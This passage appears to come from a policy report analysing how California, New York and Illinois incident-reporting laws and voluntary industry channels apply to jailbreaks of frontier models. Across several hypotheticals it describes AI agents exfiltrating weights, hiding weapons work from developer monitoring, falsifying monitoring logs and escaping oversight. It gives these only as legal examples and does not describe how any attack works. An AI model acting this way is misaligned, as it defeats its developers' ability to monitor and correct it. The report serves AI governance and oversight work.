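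A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster because of how its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
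- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

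### Access to weights and loss of control

An ordinary jailbreak does not give anyone access to a model's weights. The exception would be a jailbreak that gets an AI agent to copy the weights from its developer's servers and hand them over. Even then, the theft would be a critical safety incident only if it resulted in death or injury.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider version of this definition, which adds damage to or loss of property. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes the wider version in assessing the law, but the narrower one governs what developers must report.

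The statute does not define "loss of control". On a loose reading, a developer loses control of its model whenever a user gets past the safeguards. That would greatly expand the reporting duty, because any jailbreak that led to even one injury would be reportable, whatever the type of misuse. If a teenager jailbroke a chatbot, got instructions for self-harm and followed them, the developer would have to report it.

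A narrower reading is more plausible. The legislature's findings distinguish malicious uses of AI from malfunctions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), treats loss of control as a malfunction in which models operate harmfully "without the direct control of a human overseer". A jailbroken model that follows its user's instructions is under a human's direct control, though not the developer's.

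### Harm from a catastrophic risk

A jailbreak is most likely to become reportable when it contributes to an attack with a chemical or biological weapon. For example, an attacker might jailbreak a model, get expert-level help with a nerve agent and kill 60 people. The developer must report this if the model materially contributed, even though a human planned the attack, because the clause on weapons has no condition about human oversight.

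The answer would be less certain if the same attack killed 12 people and seriously injured 20. A risk of more than 50 casualties has arguably not materialized when there are only 32. But the statute sets no separate minimum for the resulting "harm", and it requires courts to construe the act liberally. A prosecutor could argue that an attack capable of killing hundreds was a materialized catastrophic risk, even if most of the intended victims escaped. The more natural reading requires more than 50 casualties. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), describes this kind of incident as "materialized catastrophic harm".

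The exclusion for public information works as a rough test of uplift, which the EU's definition lacks. If the model only repeated what anyone could read in a textbook, the risk from that information does not count as catastrophic. But the other source cannot be a foundation model, so a developer cannot use the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion also fits poorly when a model assembles scattered facts into a working plan, because every fact may be public even though the plan is not. The committee's analysis contrasts a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that synthesizes the information and guides the user through manufacture.

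For cyberattacks, the human oversight condition excludes most misuse of jailbroken models. The Institute for Law & AI concludes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the definition does not cover an attack directed by a human, however large. If a gang used a jailbroken model to do $2 billion of damage to hospital networks, the developer would not have to report it.

This may go slightly too far, because the text concerns supervision, not who gave the order. If the gang gave a jailbroken agent a list of targets and left it alone for a week, the attack might well have had no meaningful human supervision. Whether the developer had to report the damage would then depend on how closely the gang watched the agent, which the developer often could not determine.

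To avoid this problem, the state might argue that a jailbroken model "evades the control" of its developer because the safeguards are part of that control. But then almost any large enough attack by a person using a jailbroken model would count as a catastrophic risk, and the condition about oversight would have little effect. A court would probably apply the phrase only to models that escape control through their own conduct.

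Another obstacle is that the harm must come from a single incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that SB 53 does not define the general term "incident", so it is unclear when several attacks would count as one. If someone posted a universal jailbreak online and 500 criminals each used it to do $3 million of damage, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold. Gomez and colleagues contrast SB 53 with the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which require firms to add together related incidents that share a root cause. Under a similar rule, the 500 attacks might count as one incident because they used the same jailbreak.

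### Deception by the model

Developers must report a model that deceives them, even if the deception has harmed nobody. According to Gomez and colleagues, this is the only part of the definition of a critical safety incident that does not require confirmed harm. It does not cover a typical jailbreak, however dangerous the model's answers are, because the user is manipulating the model and the model is answering the user, not deceiving its developer.

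Some cases combine the two. A user might jailbreak an agent and tell it to hide its work on a biological weapon from the developer's monitoring. If the agent complies, it has used a deceptive technique against that monitoring, and the statute does not require the deception to be the model's own idea. The developer could argue that the model was only the user's tool, but a model that hides weapons work on request is fairly strong evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, and a cautious developer would report it.

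The exception for evaluations lets developers test for deception without reporting each success, but it fits jailbreak tests less well. Red-teamers might be trying to get weapons advice from a model when the model, without being told to, starts falsifying the logs that the developer uses to monitor it. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and this evaluation was designed to elicit forbidden advice. Read literally, the exception does not apply, and the developer would have to report the event if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that adversarial testing is meant to elicit all kinds of misbehavior, but the wording favors the literal reading.

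California said that the break-in at Hugging Face, a serious event involving AI agents, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### Dangerous help with no known victims

Gomez and colleagues identify a weakness in laws that require reports only after harm occurs. They tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and found cases in which a developer could see a model's dangerous conduct but not the harm that followed. For example, a developer might find in its logs that a jailbroken model gave a real user expert-level help with a pathogen a week earlier. If nobody is known to have fallen ill, SB 53 does not require a report, because the catastrophic risk has not materialized.

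The committee's analysis, however, lists "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" among the events that a developer must report to law enforcement immediately. A court might give this some weight, but the statute requires urgent notice only of a critical safety incident, and help with an unused weapon does not appear to be one. According to the same analysis, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

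Gomez and colleagues propose that authorities treat a model's assistance with such weapons as urgent whether or not harm has followed. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to notify it of any occurrence of smallpox. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, California's choice means that companies have less to report, but governments receive less information and so may find it harder to address future harms. After a jailbreak, the state may therefore receive no report while it could still find the user and prevent an attack.

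### Who must report, and when

The duty applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has several further duties.

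As of January 26, 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. Others have probably joined them since, as Singer and Phillips-Robins expected. The threshold can still leave out models that are easy to jailbreak. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite DeepSeek's 2025 models, which fell below the threshold even though US government tests found them far more vulnerable to jailbreaking than similar American models. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions.

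A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it, but the statute does not define that word. The period could start when the developer learns of the harm, when it links its model to the harm, or when it concludes that the event meets the legal definition. Suppose a chemical attack happens on March 1. The developer finds the attacker's conversations on March 10, and investigators confirm on March 20 that the model's advice contributed to the attack. The report could be due on March 25 or April 4.

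The earlier date is safer. A developer can amend its report when it learns more, so it doesn't need to wait for certainty. If the period started only when the developer finished its analysis, the developer could extend the deadline by working slowly.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU Code's rule that a signatory must report if it suspects its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood". It requires a large developer to publish its approach to identifying incidents, but does not directly require developers to search for them.

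If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours of discovering the risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the developer must also report to Cal OES within the usual 15 days.

The form requires only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. A developer does not have to explain how a jailbreak worked. This reduces the damage a leak could do, but Cal OES may not learn enough to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

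Reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, far less than the EU's maximum fine. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they must report but do not face this penalty if they fail to.

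### Duties that apply before an incident

A jailbreak that does not qualify as a critical safety incident can still affect a developer's other duties under SB 53. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they apply safeguards and use outside parties to assess them. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the law does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, so the consequences of a jailbreak depend on what the developer has promised in its framework.

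If a company commits in its framework to restricting a model whenever a universal jailbreak produces weapons advice, it breaks the law by leaving the model fully available after such a jailbreak. If it promises only to "monitor and respond", almost any response will comply. Developers therefore have the same reason to write vaguely as they do with the EU's Model Report. But they cannot quietly withdraw a promise, because they must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

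A developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If testers find a universal jailbreak that gets the model to give biological weapons advice, and the finding affects the result of an assessment, omitting it from the report would be hard to defend. The developer may redact details to protect public safety or its own cybersecurity. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

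If a jailbreak appears after release, SB 53 does not require the developer to update its transparency report until it releases another new or substantially modified model. Fixing a separate classifier probably does not count as modifying the model, although the developer's framework must explain how the developer decides this. In the EU, however, signatories to the Code may have to update their Model Report because of the jailbreak itself.

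Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. A summary could include a bypass that lets the company's own coding agent escape monitoring. It would not normally cover a jailbreak of the public chatbot, even a more dangerous one, so Cal OES may get no warning of that risk.

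### Calling safeguards effective despite a known jailbreak

Under SB 53, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such claims about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. The law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

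A developer that knows of a serious, unfixed jailbreak should not say without qualification that its safeguards are effective. If it says its model "reliably blocks" help with biological weapons while its own staff can repeatedly get such help, the statement is false on a point that matters to anyone judging the risk. The exception would probably not protect the developer, because it knew about the jailbreak when it made the statement.

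Less absolute claims are easier to defend. A company could truthfully say that its safeguards stop most attempts and that no safeguard is perfect. It could also call the whole system effective if a jailbreak defeats the model's training but the classifiers still catch the answers. But even a careful statement can mislead by omission. If a company already knows of a working universal jailbreak, saying "Attackers may find ways around our safeguards" wrongly suggests that nobody has found one yet.

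A system card may be accurate at release and become wrong a month later, when an outsider finds a jailbreak. SB 53 prohibits false statements but does not expressly require a developer to correct one that later becomes false. Leaving the card online might not be a violation, but repeating its claim in a sales presentation after learning of the jailbreak probably would be. A developer could avoid penalties by saying nothing, but that would not inform anyone about the weakness.

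The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the prohibition. A false claim about safeguards against sexual images would fall outside it. A false claim about safeguards against hacking might too, if a human directs the hacking. A large developer could still violate the law if its framework covers hacking and the developer lies about whether it has followed the framework.

Employees may be the most likely source of evidence about such claims. They are legally protected if they report a misleading statement or an unreported incident to the authorities and have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A member of a safety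 team could therefore tell the Attorney General about an unfixed jailbreak that the company does not have to report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this protection does not cover contractors or evaluation providers, although companies often rely on them for red-teaming.

### How Cal OES handles reports

Cal OES receives reports through a secure online portal run by its cybersecurity center. Developers and members of the public can both submit reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. An outside researcher could report a critical safety incident through the portal, but a newly discovered jailbreak would rarely meet the definition.

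Cal OES's page on the law gives no figures for reports received. From January 1, 2027, the agency must produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The figures may be too small to show much. So few companies are subject to the law, and the threshold is so high, that even one incident could be hard to describe without revealing the company involved.

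According to the Institute for Law & AI, Cal OES also lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. If a report revealed a dangerous jailbreak that still worked, Cal OES could alert other agencies but might not have the authority to order the company to fix it. The state has since proposed to expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

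*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats triage as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report recommends that the state make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, one of the writers, now works at Cal OES.

Better triage can solve only part of the problem with jailbreaks. Cal OES could prioritize public reports that describe a working bypass with expert-level weapons advice and set aside those about rude or embarrassing answers. But developers can lawfully keep most jailbreaks to themselves, so Cal OES may never receive reports of them.

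## New York and Illinois: a wider definition that was dropped

Two American bills came close to requiring reports of jailbreaks that had harmed nobody. One was California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The other was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill only after legislators agreed to replace its definition of a reportable incident with the narrower one in California law. Illinois adopted the narrower definition in July 2026.

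### The clause on failed controls

The text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through one of four kinds of event: the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, or unauthorized use of the model to cause or enable critical harm.

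New York's legislators used almost the same list. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or one of four similar events, including the critical failure of "any technical or administrative controls". Any of the four counted only if it occurred in a way that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

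The two tests of risk differ slightly in a way that matters for jailbreaks. A tester who finds a bypass doesn't make the model more dangerous, because the weakness was already there. The finding may not meet the test in California's bill, which required an increase in risk. But it could easily be evidence that the risk was higher than the developer had thought, which was enough in New York.

"Controls" in this clause is better read broadly, to include a classifier that blocks dangerous answers, though no court ever had to decide this. Such a classifier is a technical control in the ordinary sense, and New York's bill covered "any" such control. But neither bill mentioned jailbreaks in the clause, so a developer could have argued that "controls" meant something narrower, such as the security around a model's weights. In support, the developer could have noted that both bills gave controls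 on modifying the model as their example, and that both used a different word, "safeguards", for the protections developers had to put in place against critical harm.

The failure also had to be critical. If the remaining layers catch most of the dangerous answers, as they did with OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6, it is hard to call bypassing one layer a critical failure.

Most jailbreaks would have fallen outside both bills anyway, because both limited critical harm to disasters. SB 1047 covered, among other things, mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, even if the model only gave "precise instructions" for the attack. New York's bill required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by one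 of those types of weapon or by a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human intervention. A jailbreak that helped hackers black out a city could have counted in California, but probably not in New York, because humans would have carried out the attack.

New York's bill added three requirements for harm inflicted by a person. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols had to be a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm. Developers and regulators would probably have argued about the third requirement after every serious jailbreak. A developer could say that no model resists every attack, and regulators could point to a competitor's model that had resisted the same attack.

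### Which jailbreaks the two bills would have covered

| Stage | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery in testing before release | Probably not reportable | Arguable |
| Exposure on a released model | Arguable | Probably reportable if the bypass gives real help toward critical harm |
| Misuse that causes no harm | Reportable if it increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm |
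| Harm | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable if the harm is critical or shows an increased risk of critical harm |

Neither bill exempted tests. But a developer that found a bypass before release and fixed it could argue that the episode showed no increased risk to anyone. Neither bill defined the word "incident" on its own, so the developer could also argue that a weakness is not an incident until someone exploits it.

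These defenses are weaker once the model is public. Suppose an outside researcher shows that a universal jailbreak gets a public chatbot to give expert-level help with a pathogen. This is fairly strong evidence of an increased risk, because the safeguards have failed on a product millions of people can use. The developer's best reply would be to dispute the baseline. If it already assumes such jailbreaks exist, as OpenAI does, it could argue that finding one does not change its estimate of the risk.

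The New York bill would also have covered a chemical attack with 32 casualties to which a jailbroken model contributed, a case that SB 53 may not cover. The number of casualties is below the bill's threshold of 100, but the attack is clear evidence that the model could contribute to a larger one.

Both bills required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it had occurred. Reports were to go to the state's attorney general and, in New York, also to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

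The penalties for not reporting differed more. New York could have fined a developer up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. California could have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for each later one, but only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. California therefore usually couldn't have fined a developer for hiding a jailbreak that nobody had misused.

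### How New York came to adopt California's definition

After a bill passes in New York, the governor can negotiate changes to it with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, and the legislature passes those changes separately. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* calls them "chapter amendments".

Hochul's proposal crossed out the bill's original text and substituted wording almost identical to SB 53, according to people who had seen it and spoke to Axios for *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State (2025) also called it a complete rewrite and reported that legislators had won only a handful of changes to strengthen it. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025. The legislature finished passing the amendment on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's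 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The wider definition may have been law for about a week. Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions* reproduces the original text with an effective date of March 19, 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment that repealed that definition.

One argument for the change was that it would make state rules more uniform. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, aligning with California could make a patchwork of state laws less burdensome for large developers to follow, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the Act. Other opponents rejected state regulation altogether. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes their argument that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. Hochul's approval memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's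 *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), called the changes "certain clarifications", but the New York Law Journal (2025) said the governor's amendments had "dampened considerably" the law's reach.

In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Senator Andrew Gounardes's office argued that the danger was already close. It cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, said the bill only put developers' existing voluntary commitments into law.

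States have good reason to share a definition, because a company would otherwise have to judge each jailbreak by several tests. But that isn't a reason to choose the narrower definition, and New York ended up with its own deadline, regulator and penalties anyway. The sponsors' argument supports the wider wording, because if a model can already help with a biological weapon, the public depends on its safeguards, and the state has reason to want to know when they fail.

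The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains a finding that reporting keeps authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". That finding fits poorly with a definition that requires most reports only after someone is hurt.

### New York's law from January 1, 2027

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) has the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53 and the same thresholds for developers and catastrophic risk. A dangerous jailbreak that has harmed nobody is therefore not reportable in New York either, unless the model also deceives its developer in the way the definition describes. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which probably includes every major model available online.

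New York sets a stricter reporting deadline than California. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting either when it determines that one has occurred or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Counting from the earlier of the two is safer. A developer might argue that it can choose the later one, but the second starting point would then have almost no effect.

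*Example: the same chemical attack in two states*

*In the California example of a chemical attack, the developer found the attacker's conversations on March 10 and had to report by March 25 or April 4. In New York, the report is probably due on March 13, because the conversations and the news of the attack together support a reasonable belief.*

The phrase "reasonable belief" lowers how certain a developer must be, but not how much harm must occur. A developer that reasonably believes a jailbreak will soon cause a disaster has no incident to report until the disaster happens. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, which matches California's, has the same limit because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

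Developers will know least about models that other people have changed, for example by downloading the weights and training away the refusals. According to Hochul's memo, as described in Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a large developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model.

Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The department already has experience with cyber incident reports, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A report needs only the four items that California requires. Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the office can share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

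The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The section also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. After a jailbreak, that would usually be the attacker. This argument could help the developer in a dispute over the damage, but it would not excuse failing to report the incident.

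### Whether New York could bring bypasses back through regulation

Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), New York's office may adopt regulations to implement the law and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency. The examples include information after a critical safety incident and the sharing of plans and protocols. Cooley notes that California gave its agency no similar rulemaking power.

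The office could most safely use this power to ask for more detail after an incident. It could require a developer to explain which safeguards failed, whether the bypass still works and whether similar models are vulnerable. This would make reports more useful without increasing their number.

A duty to report serious bypasses before they cause any harm would be more contentious. In its favor, the office's power covers "additional" reporting, and the list of examples is open-ended. The office could create a separate report, such as a quarterly summary of universal jailbreaks that produce expert-level weapons advice, without changing the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature's finding about emerging risks would also support such a duty.

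However, "may consider" is weaker than "may require", and the legislature deleted a clause that might have covered these bypasses. A developer could argue that an agency may not restore by regulation a clause that legislators repealed. It could also argue that the penalties don't apply, since the law punishes failure to report an incident as section 1422 requires, and a bypass is not an incident under that section. The state would have to rely on a different part of the penalty clause, which covers documents that the law requires developers to transmit.

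A narrow rule of this kind could probably survive, especially if it covered only bypasses that create a catastrophic risk. A rule requiring reports of every critical failure of controls would be too similar to the repealed definition.

### Illinois: the same definition, with audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definition of a critical safety incident is the same as California's and New York's, so all three laws leave out the same jailbreaks. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated.

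| | California | New York from 2027 | Illinois from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts at | discovery | determination or facts supporting a reasonable belief | facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Report goes to | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services office | emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
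| General rulemaking power | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

In Illinois, the 72 hours run only from the facts that support a reasonable belief, so a developer cannot gain time by delaying a formal determination. The developer must also report directly to the attorney general, who alone can sue for the penalties. This direct reporting should make violations easier to punish but may also make developers more guarded about what they write. Illinois has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

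The largest difference is the yearly audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material it reasonably needs.

An audit could reveal an unreported jailbreak. If a developer ignores a jailbreak that its framework required it to act on, the auditor should record a material deviation. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send one to the state within 30 days.

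But an auditor might not arrive until months after the jailbreak. The audit also doesn't directly cover the separate section on incident reporting, although the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. The auditor has little to check if the developer makes few commitments in its framework.

Employees may disclose information sooner under the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal whistleblower procedures among the law's distinctive features. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities, much as California's does. New York's amended law has no equivalent protection for AI workers, according to Cooley.

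Illinois also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models, which may have weaker safeguards. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can let academics look for jailbreaks in a new model without first publishing a transparency report.

The law gives the Illinois agency no general rulemaking power, so legislators would have to add any duty to report bypasses. The agency can recommend changes in its yearly reports, which begin by January 1, 2029. Cities cannot add such a duty because the law reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

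### The federal government and the state laws

Federal law could remove these duties or partly replace them. In 2025, Congress rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation by a nearly unanimous vote, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. Supporters soon revived the idea. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). By March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. The California and New York laws remain valid unless Congress or the courts act, according to Cooley.

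A company could also challenge the laws under the Constitution. Writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that states may not place excessive burdens on interstate commerce, even when Congress has not acted, and that the California and New York bills of the time risked doing so. The argument is weaker against a requirement to file a short report on a rare disaster than against New York's original ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which the amendment removed.

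When Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, developers would no longer have to report even a jailbreak that had contributed to mass casualties, unless some other law required it.

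New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal reporting duty. New York's office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that uses the substitute must send New York copies of its federal reports, and breaking the federal standard counts as breaking state law. If federal guidance recommended reporting serious bypasses before any harm occurred, New York could enforce that recommendation against developers that had chosen to follow the guidance, though few would choose it while the state's own rule required less.

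Unlike New York, Illinois accepts a federal law in place of its own only if that law also requires independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting. A federal law that required reporting without audits could replace New York's reporting rule but not the Illinois law, unless Congress expressly overrode both.

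## Voluntary commitments and channels for disclosing jailbreaks

Developers have also made safety promises that no statute requires. Several cover jailbreaks that have harmed nobody, which most of the laws leave out. But the information usually goes to the company's own board or to other developers, and governments can rarely enforce the promises.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

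On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The term covers AI in general and is President Trump's preferred name for it, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

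1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

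A jailbreak can fall within this scheme even if it has harmed nobody. If a bypass gets a model to help with a chemical weapon, a control has failed, and the internal team should notice and get it fixed. But the only reports Mascellino describes go to the board committee. Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, mentions any promise to report incidents or vulnerabilities to the government.

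A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Deutscher says the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, so signing may have changed little. The accord could still matter later. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could include a shared rule on reporting jailbreaks, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

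The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems, which supports an executive order of June 2, 2026. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had decided not to publish the framework. On September 9, a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to release it. As long as the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether it calls for developers to report jailbreaks, or whether they do.

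Developers can also tell the government about a jailbreak informally. Many have their own voluntary channels with federal bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, asked for clearer guidance on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to agencies. An incident report in California would stay confidential, but a developer that isn't sure the same is true of a voluntary warning may leave out the details that would make it useful.

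### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs a channel that comes closer to a reporting system for jailbreaks. In March 2025, all its member firms signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities specific to frontier AI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists jailbreaks as its first example of a vulnerability. The agreement covers a jailbreak even if nobody has misused it, but the jailbreak must bear on a serious risk to national security or public safety, such as weapons of mass destruction or advanced cyberattacks, so a technique that only makes a chatbot swear is not covered.

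As of June 2026, the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not a member, although it later signed the White House accord. It might therefore never learn through the Forum about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. This is a serious gap, because xAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members have used the channel to exchange collections of jailbreaks. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements, but the update doesn't include the number of jailbreaks shared or the time companies took to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel.

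The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's descriptions of it mention no penalties. It "enables" members to share information, so a company that doesn't disclose a jailbreak probably isn't violating it. The terms are stricter for recipients, who may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving defenses, testing models or preparing for incidents. Using a rival's jailbreak report in advertising would clearly violate those terms.

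Governments do not take part in the agreement, although the Frontier Model Forum is exploring ways to share information with them. The Forum wants to keep information sharing separate from legal reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies would share less if taking part exposed them to reporting duties. The Forum considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses and other early warnings, and warns that a broad legal duty could make serious reports harder to find among trivial ones.

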